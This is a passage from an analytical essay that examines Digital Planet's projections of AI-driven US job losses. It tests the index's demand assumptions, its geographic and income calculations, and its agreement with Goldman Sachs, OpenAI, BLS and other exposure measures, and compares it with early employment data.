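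The economic argument for the pipeline doesn't depend on this correlation. If AI lets five analysts do the work of six, an employer with a fixed amount of analysis to do needs one fewer analyst. It can reduce its staff by hiring fewer juniors, as Digital Planet expects. This argument holds even if AI doesn't take over any whole task.

It does require the amount of work to stay roughly fixed or grow more slowly than productivity. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker becomes able to make ten a day and customers still want only ten, the firm needs one worker. If lower prices attract enough new customers, the firm employs more than ten.

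The effect on employment depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If output per worker rises by a factor of g and prices fall in the same proportion, employment changes by a factor of g^(ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity. The table shows the result when each worker produces 50% more.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in employment |
| --- | --- |
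| 0.5 | −18% |
| 1 | none |
| 1.5 | +22% |

The same productivity gain can therefore shrink one occupation and expand another. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) also cites growing demand as a reason exposure predicts job loss poorly, though the company has an interest in that conclusion. The index's job-loss formula reflects how demand responded in the past but applies one average response to every occupation. If companies would buy far more software at a lower price but not many more press releases, the index overstates the risk to programmers relative to public relations specialists.

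More output doesn't guarantee more jobs. Angelo reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues AI will help companies grow and hire, as cheap Chinese inputs did. Slok cites a 50% rise in the real value of US manufacturing between 2001 and 2024, but manufacturing employment fell over the same period. For workers in that sector, his example therefore supports Digital Planet's side.

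Imas also questions whether losing some tasks makes a worker less valuable. In a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, a job's output is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, so one badly done task lowers the value of the rest. When AI takes over a task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Suppose a job has four equal tasks, each done at quality 1. If AI takes one, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three, so the quality of each rises to 4/3 and their combined quality to (4/3)³, or about 2.4. Total output then rises as long as the AI's quality is above 0.42. Few jobs fit this model exactly, but many have tasks that depend on one another in this way.

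By this reasoning, the workers most at risk are those whose jobs consist of a few core tasks, because automating the last of them lets an employer save a whole salary. This nearly reverses the index's ranking of two large occupations. Imas thinks management consultants could see higher pay and perhaps more jobs, since AI would leave them more time for clients, but the index projects a 31% loss for management analysts, the official category that includes consultants. Imas is more worried about truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving and who face competition from self-driving trucks, while in the index driving reduces the projected loss.

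The time horizon explains some of this disagreement, since offices already use chatbots while self-driving trucks still operate on limited routes. The model also doesn't imply that consultants will stay safe. As one reader replied to Imas, a worker could become more valuable as AI takes over task after task, then abruptly lose the job when only one task is left.

Early employment data support treating augmentation and automation separately. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records up to September 2025 and found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations. The changes were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than augments it. If augmentation led to job losses as readily as automation, employment changes in the two groups of occupations should have been more similar.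 Digital Planet itself advises businesses to treat AI as "augmentation first, not replacement", which would do little for workers if augmentation only led to the same losses more slowly.

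## From occupations to industries, places and incomes

Digital Planet calculates the loss rate for an industry, metropolitan area or state by applying each occupation's national loss rate to the jobs that OEWS counted there, then dividing the total loss by total employment. Programmers at a bank in New York therefore have the same projected loss rate as programmers at a hospital in Nebraska.

### An example with two towns

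Suppose the only workers in two towns are programmers and roofers. Programmers lose 55% of their jobs, as in the index, and roofers lose none (the index puts their loss below 1%).

| | Small town | Large town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programmers | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Roofers | 8,000 | 95,000 |
| All jobs | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Jobs lost | 1,100 | 2,750 |
| Share of jobs lost | 11% | 2.75% |

The large town loses more jobs, but the small town loses a larger share of its jobs, 11%. The shares differ only because programmers hold 20% of the jobs in the small town and 5% in the large one.

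In the real results too, two places with the same mix of occupations get the same percentage, even if employers in one adopt AI years before employers in the other, or demand for the work differs. San Jose and San Francisco are home to many of the companies that hire programmers to build AI, but the index gives programmers there the national rate.

The index also leaves out knock-on losses. A programmer who loses a job spends less in local shops and restaurants, and some of those businesses cut staff. If every ten lost programming jobs in the small town cost one more job in a shop or café, the total loss would be 1,210 jobs instead of 1,100. The index assigns cooks and waiters the same low rates in a town losing a ninth of its jobs as in one losing almost none. This omission matters because the index invites comparison with the Rust Belt, where knock-on losses caused much of the damage when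 factories closed.

Missing data also distort the results for small areas. OEWS doesn't publish a figure for every occupation in every area, and Digital Planet drops the incomplete entries, which removes those jobs from both the losses and the total. If OEWS withheld the number of programmers in the small town above, the index would show a loss of zero. Real areas have hundreds of occupations, so the error will usually be much smaller, but differences of a few tenths of a point between small areas are not reliable.

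### Industries

| Sector | Share of jobs lost | Jobs lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | 18.3% | 522,000 |
| Finance and insurance | 16.5% | 1.0 million |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 15.6% | 1.7 million |
| Management of companies (mostly head offices) | 14.1% | 390,000 |
| Educational services | 8.3% | 1.1 million |
| Government | 7.8% | 757,000 |
| Manufacturing | 4.3% | 534,000 |
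| Retail trade | 3.8% | 596,000 |
| Health care and social assistance | 3.6% | 819,000 |
| Construction | 2.9% | 237,000 |
| Accommodation and food services | 0.6% | 84,000 |

These are 11 of the 20 sectors in Digital Planet's results for the median scenario. The top four account for about 15% of the jobs in the analysis and 39% of the projected losses. Health care has a low rate of job loss but loses more jobs than the information sector because it employs about eight times as many people.

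Digital Planet attributes the high rates to digital, rules-based work, such as coding support, insurance claims and banks' identity checks on customers. That may be right, but the calculation includes no data on how any industry uses AI. An accountant counts the same in a bank, a hospital and a school district. The ranking therefore reflects which sectors employ many programmers, analysts and writers. It doesn't account for financial regulation that might slow banks' adoption of AI, or for the possibility that public employers will cut staff less readily than private ones.

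### The "Wired Belts"

The "Wired Belts", Digital Planet's knowledge-work counterpart to the Rust Belt, are scattered across separate metro areas. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Chakravorti counted 14 "knowledge-driven metros", including San Jose, Raleigh-Durham, New York and Seattle.

The San Jose metropolitan area, which covers much of Silicon Valley, has the highest projected job loss of any, at 9.9%. Washington, Durham, San Francisco, Seattle, Austin, Boston and Raleigh also rank high. Five university towns or areas are in the top 25 (Durham-Chapel Hill, Boulder, Ithaca, Madison and Ann Arbor). Among the 25 largest metropolitan areas, San Antonio, Riverside-San Bernardino, St. Louis and Orlando are some of the least affected.

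Several of the smaller high-risk places have an explanation other than universities, though GlobeSt, a property trade publication, describes all the smaller ones as university-centred. Olympia and Tallahassee are state capitals, and Lexington Park in Maryland grew up around a naval air station. Like Boulder, these places have a high proportion of office and technical work, whether the employer is a university, a state government or a defence contractor.

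Digital Planet writes that in such places "the smaller workforce base amplifies the percentage impact". This is a mistake, because a large town with the same mix of jobs would have the same percentage loss. Small places do appear more often at both ends of a ranking, because one university or factory can dominate local employment, while a large city has many employers. Several of the places with the lowest losses are also small, including Kokomo, Indiana, and Enid, Oklahoma.

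The order changes when places are ranked by the number of jobs lost instead of the percentage. New York, Los Angeles, Washington, Chicago, Dallas, Boston, San Francisco and Atlanta then have the largest losses. New York loses more than 600,000 jobs. This appears to be the figure for the whole metropolitan area, which has about 9 million jobs in the analysis, so the loss is roughly 7%. New York ranks first mainly because of its size, since its rate is not far above the national rate of 6%.

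| | Largest share of jobs lost | Largest number of jobs lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metropolitan areas | San Jose, Washington, Durham, San Francisco | New York, Los Angeles, Washington, Chicago |
| States and the District of Columbia | District of Columbia, Massachusetts, Virginia, Maryland | California, Texas, New York, Florida |

People planning a national retraining programme need to know the number of jobs lost in each place, because it shows where most of the affected workers are, while a mayor worried about the local tax base has more use for the share. California, Texas, New York, Florida and Illinois account for four in ten lost jobs, largely because more than a third of Americans live in those five states.

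The District of Columbia has the highest loss of any state-level jurisdiction, at 11.3%, according to The Fletcher School. Comparing it with states is a little unfair, since the District is the office-filled centre of a metropolitan area, while states include suburbs, farms and factories. The Washington metropolitan area, which includes the suburbs, ranks below San Jose, so its loss must be under 9.9%. OEWS also records jobs by workplace, and many people who work in the District live in Maryland or Virginia, so much of the lost income would fall in those states. The job counts predate the federal staff cuts of 2025, which changed the area's mix of occupations.

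Digital Planet also reports that Kansas is 12 places more vulnerable "than expected" and Alaska 13 places safer. It doesn't explain what it expected, but the comparison is probably with each state's exposure rank. A place's exposure score is the average of its occupations' scores, weighted by employment. In Digital Planet's example, the 63,940 workers counted in Abilene, Texas, have an average exposure of 0.50. Exposure and projected job loss come from different data, so some states will rank differently on the two. A 12-place difference may also reflect a small difference in percentage, because many states in the middle of the ranking probably have similar percentages.

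### How the income figure works

The $757 billion in the median scenario is the sum of the lost jobs' pay, using the median for each occupation. New York accounts for about $70 billion of it, and Los Angeles, Washington, San Francisco, Chicago, Dallas and Boston for at least $20 billion each.

Digital Planet expresses the loss as a share of all income by dividing it by total pay, which it calculates as employment multiplied by mean (average) pay. For the lost jobs, it uses median pay, which is lower than the mean in most occupations because a few very high earners raise the mean but hardly affect the median. The calculation therefore values lost jobs at a lower rate than the jobs it compares them with.

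Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers, every occupation loses 10% of its jobs, and every occupation has median pay of $80,000 and mean pay of $100,000.

- lost income = 100 × $80,000 = $8 million
- total income = 1,000 × $100,000 = $100 million
- reported income loss = 8%

The industry loses 10% of its jobs in every occupation, but the method reports that it loses only 8% of its income.

Digital Planet chose median pay because extreme incomes don't distort it and because it expects AI to most affect entry-level workers, who earn less than the average for their occupation. That is a reasonable argument for the dollar figure, and if mostly beginners lose their jobs, even the median may be too high. But the share of income depends partly on this assumption about who loses their job. If the losses fell evenly on junior and senior staff, the national figure of 7.5% would be too low, and with mean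 pay 10% above median pay in the affected occupations, it would be a little over 8%.

### Does finance lose its lower-paid jobs?

The mismatch matters most for a ratio that Digital Planet calculates for each industry:

income ratio = share of income lost ÷ share of jobs lost

Digital Planet reads a ratio above 1 as a sign that an industry loses mainly its better-paid jobs, and a ratio below 1 as a sign that it loses mainly its lower-paid ones. Finance and insurance has the lowest ratio, 0.89, with losses of 16.5% of its jobs and 14.6% of its income. Digital Planet concludes from this that finance mostly loses clerical, administrative and data-processing jobs.

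But in the example above, the ratio is 0.8 even though every occupation loses jobs at the same rate. The neutral value is median pay divided by mean pay across the industry, rather than 1, and in finance it can be well below 1. Figures for 2024 from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) show how much median and mean pay differ in common finance occupations.

| Occupation | Median pay | Median as a share of mean |
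| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance sales agents | $60,400 | 74% |
| Loan officers | $73,640 | 87% |
| Accountants and auditors | $87,980 | 87% |

If the average for the whole sector were 87%, a ratio of 0.89 would mean that the threatened jobs pay slightly more than other jobs in finance, not less, as Digital Planet concludes. Three occupations are too few to establish the sector's average. The sector also employs about 330,000 bank tellers, whose pay probably varies much less, and jobs like these would bring the average closer to 100%. Digital Planet's conclusion holds only if the average is above 89%.

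The dollar figures also count against the claim. Finance loses $88.8 billion in income and about 1.0 million jobs, or roughly $89,000 per job. That is about the median pay of an accountant in the sector and far more than a clerk earns. Some of the lost jobs are surely clerical, but many must be well paid for the average to be that high. Digital Planet could test its conclusion by using the same kind of average in both parts of the ratio, and its spreadsheet already has the figures to do this.

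Information, professional services, head offices and education also have ratios below 1 (0.94 to 0.99), and the same doubt applies to them. The opposite finding for manufacturing, which has a ratio of 1.40, is more reliable. The mismatch tends to lower the ratio, so correcting the mismatch would probably strengthen the conclusion that factories' office staff and other better-paid employees are more at risk than production workers.

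### Income at risk and income lost

The $757 billion is an upper limit on what households would lose, but Digital Planet sometimes treats it as the loss itself. It writes that AI could reduce household income by 2 to 15%, and compares the sum to a "wipeout" of an economy the size of Belgium's, or South Korea's if AI is adopted faster.

Those comparisons are misleading because Belgium's gross domestic product is the value of everything the country produces, and the harm to workers can be severe without any fall in production. If AI takes over an analyst's work, the work still gets done, and the analyst's former pay goes to the employer as profit, to customers through lower prices or to the company that supplies the AI. Digital Planet itself expects productivity gains to raise local output and tax revenue. Comparing the lost pay with other countries' total wages would make more sense.

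Most people who lose a job find another. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) covers 3.3 million people who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years with the same employer. Their jobs ended because the workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position. In January 2026, 66.1% were working again, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had left the labour force.

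Many of those who found work earned less than before. About 49% of the people who moved from one full-time job to another and reported their earlier pay earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% two years earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 7. Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs* breaks this group down further.

| Pay in the new full-time job | Workers | Share of those reporting |
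| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 20% lower | 369,000 | 27% |
| Lower by less than 20% | 317,000 | 24% |
| The same, or higher by less than 20% | 354,000 | 26% |
| At least 20% higher | 302,000 | 23% |

Based on these results, workers might lose roughly $300 billion of the $757 billion a year. This rough estimate assumes that the 34% without work earn nothing and the rest earn 10% less on average, which would reduce total earnings by about 40%. The assumed 10% cut includes some allowance for people who moved to part-time work.

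The true figure could be higher, because the survey describes a labour market without job losses like those the index projects. Including people with shorter tenure, 7.4 million workers lost jobs for these reasons over the three years, or about 2.5 million a year. The index's 9.3 million would add 1.9 million a year if spread over five years, or almost 4.7 million a year over two. If many of the people losing jobs were programmers and analysts looking for similar work in the same cities, finding a job would take longer and new employers could offer lower pay.

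On the other hand, if an employer leaves a position empty after someone retires, nobody's pay falls. A graduate who would have filled it may end up in a worse job or none, but probably loses less than the median pay the index assigns to the position.

Workers who lost jobs in the sectors at the top of the index have had mixed success finding new work. Only 57.9% of those from finance and insurance and 59.4% of those from professional and technical services were working again, compared with 76.8% from information, the sector with the highest projected loss. These differences are uncertain because the survey's samples for single sectors are small, and the survey doesn't record whether AI contributed to a job loss.

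### Earnings over the following decade

Data collected within three years of a job loss can't show its effects on later pay. Economists at Goldman Sachs tracked more than 20,000 people from two generations, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s. They identified the occupations where technology had reduced employment most in each decade, then compared people who had lost jobs in those occupations with other displaced workers and with people who had never lost a job. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the results in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*.

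Workers displaced by technology took about a month longer to find a new job than other displaced workers, and their pay fell by over 3% more when they found one. Over the next ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Many had moved to more routine jobs that required less analysis and contact with people, because technology had also made their old skills less valuable. A recession lengthened their unemployment by about three weeks more than it did for other displaced workers.

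The losses were about half as large for younger, college-educated and urban workers. Workers like these live in the Wired Belts, so a programmer in San Jose may recover better than a steelworker in Ohio did. The index can't reflect this because it counts every lost job equally.

Retraining also helped. People who took a vocational or technical course within three years of losing their job saw their wages grow about 2 percentage points more over the decade, and were 10 points less likely to become unemployed again. Part of the difference may arise because people with more energy or better prospects are more likely to enrol.

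The reassuring result for educated workers depends on their having recovered by moving into more analytical occupations, which computers made more valuable. The index projects that analytical occupations will now lose some of the largest shares of their jobs. If that happens, displaced workers will have fewer such jobs to move into, and their earnings could take longer to recover than those of educated workers in earlier decades.

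## How other measures judge the same jobs

News reports and policy papers often quote other estimates of AI's effect on American jobs alongside the index's figure of 9.3 million, but most of these estimates measure something else. Goldman Sachs forecasts how many workers AI will displace (Fortune, 2026). *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) adds up the pay for skills that AI can perform. OpenAI sorts occupations into four groups by the kind of change it expects. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) grades occupations by exposure in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) and projects employment ten years ahead in its *Employment Projections* (2026).

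| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Planet, median scenario | Jobs lost, ignoring new jobs | 2 to 5 years | 9.3 million (6%) |
| Goldman Sachs, January 2026 | Jobs displaced | While firms adopt AI | 6 to 7% |
| Goldman Sachs, July 2026 | Workers displaced | 10 years | 15 million (9%) |
| Iceberg Index | Pay for skills that AI can perform | None (2025 technology) | $1.2 trillion (11.7%) |
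| OpenAI | Jobs in occupations at higher automation risk | Short term | 18% of jobs |
| BLS exposure categories | Occupations more exposed than others | None | 206 rated "very high" |
| BLS projections | Net change in jobs from all causes | 2025 to 2035 | +5.9 million (+3.5%) |

### Goldman Sachs's displacement forecast

The bank's economists Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong reached a figure close to the index's using a different method. They estimate that AI could automate 25% of all work hours, but they base their estimate of job losses on a forecast that AI will raise labour productivity by 15%. Using the historical relationship between productivity gains and job losses, they estimate losses of 6 to 7%. If every worker produced 15% more, employers could get the same output from 13% fewer workers, so the forecast implies that about half of the possible saving in labour turns into job losses.

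By the index's rule of thumb (0.75 points of job loss per point of automation), a 6% job loss corresponds to about 8% of work automated. Goldman starts with three times as much work, 25%, and converts it into job losses at about a third of the rate. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the 25% is work AI could automate and the 8% is work AI will have automated within the index's horizon. Still, two calculations with such different steps can reach the same total by coincidence, so their agreement doesn't confirm the index's conversion of tasks into jobs.

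In July 2026 Briggs gave a higher figure on the bank's podcast. He expects AI to displace about 9% of the workforce, or 15 million people, within ten years, according to the payroll association GPA in *Goldman Sachs forecasts AI could displace 15 million workers* (2026). That total is higher than the index's 9.3 million, but the pace is slower, at 1.5 million a year compared with at least 1.9 million for the index. The new figure is still within Goldman's earlier range of 3 to 14%.

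### The Iceberg Index

The Iceberg Index, built by researchers at MIT, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and several state bodies, describes each of 923 occupations as a set of skills from a list of more than 32,000, and matches the skills to over 13,000 AI tools. A skill counts as automatable if a language model can perform it using an existing tool. The index weights the skills by importance and prevalence, then values them using the occupation's pay. If workers in an occupation earn $10 billion a year in total and AI tools cover skills worth 20% of that, the occupation adds $2 billion to the national figure, whether or not any employer uses the tools.

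Chopra and colleagues call the result a measure of maximum technical exposure and compare it to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where earthquakes are a risk but not when they will happen. They write that financial analysts will not disappear, even though AI may handle much of their document processing and routine analysis. Digital Planet projects that the same occupation will lose 25% of its jobs.

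In the index's median scenario, the lost jobs account for 7.5% of all pay, nearly two thirds of the 11.7% that Chopra and colleagues consider technically exposed. In the faster scenario they account for about 15%, more than the whole exposed amount. The figures are compatible because the index projects forward and AI has improved a great deal since 2025. Losing a job also means losing all of its pay, including pay for tasks that AI can't do. But accepting both figures means believing either that employers will turn most of the 2025 exposure into lost jobs within five years, or that exposure is growing fast.

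The two measures differ more sharply on geography. Chopra and colleagues distinguish a smaller, visible layer of exposure in computing and technology jobs, where AI adoption is already under way. This layer represents 2.2% of pay, about $211 billion, and is mostly in coastal technology hubs. The full measure adds administrative, financial and professional work, which spreads the exposure across all states. Digital Planet's Wired Belts look more like the visible layer, because the heavy share of coding and writing in its chatbot data pushes technology hubs up the ranking. If AI use spreads to ordinary administrative work, job losses could fall more evenly across the country than Digital Planet's map shows.

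To check their method, Chopra and colleagues tested whether workers often move between occupations with similar skill profiles. The profiles identified 85% of the common moves. This supports their description of jobs, but it isn't evidence that AI can perform the skills they count as automatable.

### OpenAI's four groups

OpenAI's framework, by Alex Martin Richmond, considers not only exposure but also whether the job needs a person and whether customers would buy more of the work if it became cheaper. A job may need a person because it involves physical work, a licence or legal responsibility, or a relationship, as in teaching. For example, court reporters are among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, but in most jurisdictions the law still requires a human to certify each transcript.

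OpenAI puts highly exposed occupations in the group at higher automation risk if they don't strictly need a person and their customers wouldn't buy much more. Those that do need a person but have limited demand "will reorganize", possibly with fewer workers. Those with enough extra demand could grow. OpenAI then compares the groups with records of how people use ChatGPT for work.

| Group | Share of jobs | Work time that AI could affect | Work time with matching ChatGPT use |
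| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% |

OpenAI treats the usage figures as validation because use is highest in the group at most risk. But use is almost as high in the group that could grow, so it doesn't separate the occupations that OpenAI expects to shrink from those it expects to expand. That separation depends mostly on an estimate of demand from GPT-5.4. OpenAI asked the model how much more of an occupation's output people would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10%.

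OpenAI acknowledges that these answers are rough approximations and the least directly observed part of the framework. The model's elasticities for teachers range from −0.3 to −0.45, while the published estimate that OpenAI cites for comparison, from Wisconsin, is −0.72. The model rated demand for software developers' work among the most responsive to price, which favours growth, but Digital Planet projects that developers will lose more income than any other occupation. OpenAI, unlike Digital Planet, rightly lets the response vary between occupations, but it has no measurements of how demand for software or legal advice reacts to AI.

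OpenAI took the exposure ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that these ratings describe language models of early 2023. The second column of percentages therefore probably understates what AI can do now.

OpenAI and Digital Planet both divide a task's share of chatbot use by its share of all work, but OpenAI handles the result better by capping it, so a task with far more use than expected counts only as fully "realized". Digital Planet doesn't cap the result, and its most heavily used activity sets the scale for all the others. OpenAI's measure still doesn't show the absolute level of use, because a task counts as fully realized when its share of ChatGPT use matches its share of work, even if few of the people who do it use ChatGPT.

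The 18% of jobs at higher risk is about 27 million jobs, nearly three times the index's total. OpenAI says its groups are not job-loss forecasts, and the 27 million includes every job in the affected occupations, not just those that might disappear.

### The Bureau of Labor Statistics

BLS sorts occupations into low, moderate, high and very high AI exposure. According to TechInformed, BLS combined five existing sources, three that estimate what AI could do and two that record how people use Claude and Copilot. The categories are relative, so some occupations would be in the top category even if AI could do little of any job. They also don't distinguish automation from augmentation. Web developers are in the top category and near the top of Digital Planet's ranking, but both results draw on conversations with the same two chatbots, so they don't independently confirm each other.

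The Bureau's employment projections are a bigger challenge to the index.

| Occupation | Projected loss in the index, 2 to 5 years | BLS projected change, 2025 to 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writers and authors | 57% | 0% (500 fewer jobs out of 140,300) |
| Computer programmers | 55% | +7.3% for computer and mathematical occupations as a group |
| Web developers | 46% | nearly +4% |

The figure for writers comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors*, which includes self-employed people in its job count, unlike the index. The figure for the computer and mathematical group may hide a decline in programming jobs, because the group also includes data scientists, whose numbers the Bureau expects to rise by 34.6%.

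The forecasts for writers and web developers conflict, even though the index counts gross job losses and the Bureau counts the net change. Growing demand could in principle replace the jobs lost to AI, but growth on the scale required is unlikely. If AI removed 57% of writers' jobs, the remaining jobs would have to multiply by 2.3 to bring employment back to its starting level by 2035. Web developers' jobs would have to almost double after their projected loss.

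The BLS forecast is weak evidence against the index, because its assumptions exclude much of what the index is meant to estimate. BLS assumes technology will advance at its historical pace and adjusts for AI only where it finds convincing evidence of a lasting change. It says its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than before. It also assumes full employment in 2035, so its total can't show mass unemployment whatever AI does. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the BLS method would project higher output and the same number of jobs.

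The assumption about pace looks increasingly hard to defend for the technology itself, given AI's recent progress on the Remote Labor Index. Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics has barely changed its projections. In the previous edition, for 2024 to 2034, it expected office and administrative support to shrink by 3.9%, or 761,900 jobs. The new figures are 4.0% and 752,100. The Bureau defends this caution on the grounds that technology has usually changed occupations gradually, because employers took time to reorganise work. That is a better reason to doubt that change will be fast than to expect as many writers in 2035 as there are today.

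The projections are more useful as a guide to which office jobs were already declining. The Bureau expects employment to fall 34% for word processors and typists, 26% for data entry keyers and 5% (141,800 jobs) for customer service representatives. It doesn't attribute all such declines to AI. Telephone operators, for example, are losing work to automated phone systems.

An earlier study, the Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work*, also found this split between professional and clerical work. Erik Vasilauskas and Mike Horrigan scored occupations on 16 kinds of task that AI might take over, then looked up the Bureau's projections for 2023 to 2033. The Bureau projected that employment would grow for exposed professionals such as accountants and engineers and decline for payroll clerks and data entry workers. Vasilauskas and Horrigan conclude that AI will augment the professionals,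 but their evidence for growth is the Bureau's projection, which assumes a historical pace of change.

### Which workers could cope with losing their jobs

Clerical workers also stand out in Manning and Aguirre's GovAI study of adaptive capacity, meaning how well workers could manage a move to another job. An analyst with savings and skills that many local employers want can search for longer, and has more jobs to apply for, than a clerk with neither. Manning and Aguirre scored 356 occupations, covering 95.9% of the US workforce, on worker characteristics that matter when changing jobs.

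They found that more exposed workers tend to have higher adaptive capacity. In the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million workers (71%) have above-median capacity, while 6.1 million (16%), mostly clerical and administrative workers, have low capacity. The remaining 4.5 million are in between.

This changes which workers look most in need of help. In a hypothetical case, AI eliminates the jobs of 30% of 100,000 analysts and 15% of 100,000 clerks. Each displaced analyst loses the equivalent of three months' pay before recovering, and each displaced clerk loses nine. In total, the analysts lose 90,000 months of pay and the clerks lose 135,000. A ranking by projected job loss would put the analysts first, at twice the clerks' rate, even though the clerks lose more pay as a group.

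Digital Planet's income figures give still more weight to well-paid workers, because a lost software job removes more income than a lost clerical job. Dollar totals suit a state treasury estimating its tax revenue, but a retraining programme that relied on them would focus on the people who, on average, need help least.

The 26.5 million workers with above-median capacity aren't necessarily safe. Above-median capacity means only that they are better placed than workers in other occupations, and even in an occupation with a high average, some people have no savings or have skills that few employers need. Mass displacement would also make it harder for the whole group to find work, so Manning and Aguirre's results are most reliable for deciding whom to help first when displacement is limited. A practical ranking would multiply each occupation's projected job loss by the expected harm to each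 displaced worker, and Digital Planet's figures could supply the job-loss projections.

### How far exposure scores agree

Many exposure measures rely on an AI model to judge what AI can do. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), tests how much the choice of model matters. The researchers had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 rate the same O*NET tasks using the time-saving test of Eloundou and colleagues, then compared the results with the original GPT-4 ratings.

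The average share of tasks rated as exposed ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the AI model. According to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), the models agreed on only 57 to 73% of task labels. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that the share of occupations at high risk varied even more, from 3% with one model to 51% with another. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them much lower. Yin says the rankings "barely correlate with each other".

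Such differences can reverse the findings of employment research. Economists often estimate AI's effect by comparing how employment changed after ChatGPT's release in more and less exposed occupations or places. When Yin and colleagues did this with each set of scores, the largest estimated effect on individuals was 2.4 times the smallest. For counties, one set of scores gave a statistically significant negative effect and another a positive effect that was not significant.

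Other tests found much closer agreement on rankings. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* uses a different rubric that rates how feasible it is to train AI on each task by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Gemini 3.8 Flash's scores for occupations correlated at 0.971 with GPT-5.6 Luna's and 0.965 with GLM-5.3's. All three models ranked computer and mathematical occupations highest, office and administrative support second, and construction lowest. Their average scores were also similar, between 29.0 and 33.1. The rubric may be easier to apply consistently, or newer models may give more similar scores. In either case, the scores could still be wrong, because models with similar training can make the same mistakes.

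The level of exposure is harder to determine. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) used nine AI raters to score British jobs from 0 to 1. Their average scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.46, but the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. Modest disagreements between raters can change this share a lot because many jobs score close to the cutoff. The study therefore uses only each job's rank. Headlines about the percentage of jobs "at high risk" usually depend on such a cutoff.

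Measures based on records of real conversations instead of AI ratings still have this problem. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) repeated an employment analysis, changing only the AI platform that supplied the exposure data. The estimated effect on employment after ChatGPT's release changed by a factor of 1.9, and data from one company's consumer and business services gave effects in opposite directions. Platform data reflect who the users are as well as what AI can do, so a version of the index based on business use could rank some occupations quite differently.

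### Findings that depend on the method

Cognitive office work ranks high and manual work ranks low in almost all of these measures, including the Iceberg Index, OpenAI's exposure figures and Digital Planet's projections. The pattern appears whether researchers start from AI ratings, lists of tools or chatbot conversations, so it probably doesn't depend on any one dataset.

Some of the agreement comes from what the scores have in common. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, found that two of the most cited scores, from Felten and colleagues and Eloundou and colleagues, largely restate how much cognitive work an occupation involves. Digital Planet's exposure score uses both. Scores that mostly measure cognitive work will agree with each other without containing much information about AI, and they won't distinguish well between two desk jobs that AI affects very differently.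 In the survey by Bick and colleagues, exposure scores explained only part of the variation in how much workers use AI.

The low ranking of manual work also depends on which technology a measure covers. Older measures of computerisation put lower-paid workers in repetitive jobs at greater risk, according to the research brief *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026). The Iceberg Index leaves out robots, and better robots could raise the scores of warehouse or kitchen jobs.

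The measures differ more in how they rank jobs within office work. Digital Planet projects the highest losses for writers, programmers and designers, whereas the Bureau projects that clerical jobs will shrink and computer jobs will grow. Digital Planet may be underestimating the risk to clerical work, because its Claude data leave out business traffic. Concern about clerical workers has the broader support, because they rank high on exposure, the Bureau already expects their numbers to fall, and many have little capacity to adapt.

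The estimated number of jobs lost depends most on the method. Only Digital Planet and Goldman Sachs estimate it, and each had to choose how to convert automation or productivity into displacement. The Iceberg Index, OpenAI's groups and the Bureau's exposure categories can't show which estimate is more accurate, because none of them includes a figure for how many workers employers will do without.

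## What employment data show so far

American job totals haven't changed nearly as much as the index projects. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

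The table converts these figures and the index's totals into monthly rates, assuming the index's losses spread evenly over its horizon.

| | Jobs per month |
| --- | --- |
| Layoffs that companies attributed to AI, May 2023 to October 2026 | about 5,000 |
| Goldman's estimate of AI's net effect in affected industries, June 2026 | about 11,000 |
| Index, slower adoption, over five years | 45,000 |
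| Index, median scenario, over five years | 155,000 |
| Index, median scenario, over two years | 388,000 |

Goldman's estimate of 11,000 is net of any jobs AI added in those industries, while the index counts only losses. Low unemployment is also consistent with the index, because people who lose one job and find another don't stay unemployed. But the observed rates are so far below the median scenario that job losses would have to accelerate steeply for the index to be right.

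### What layoff announcements miss and overstate

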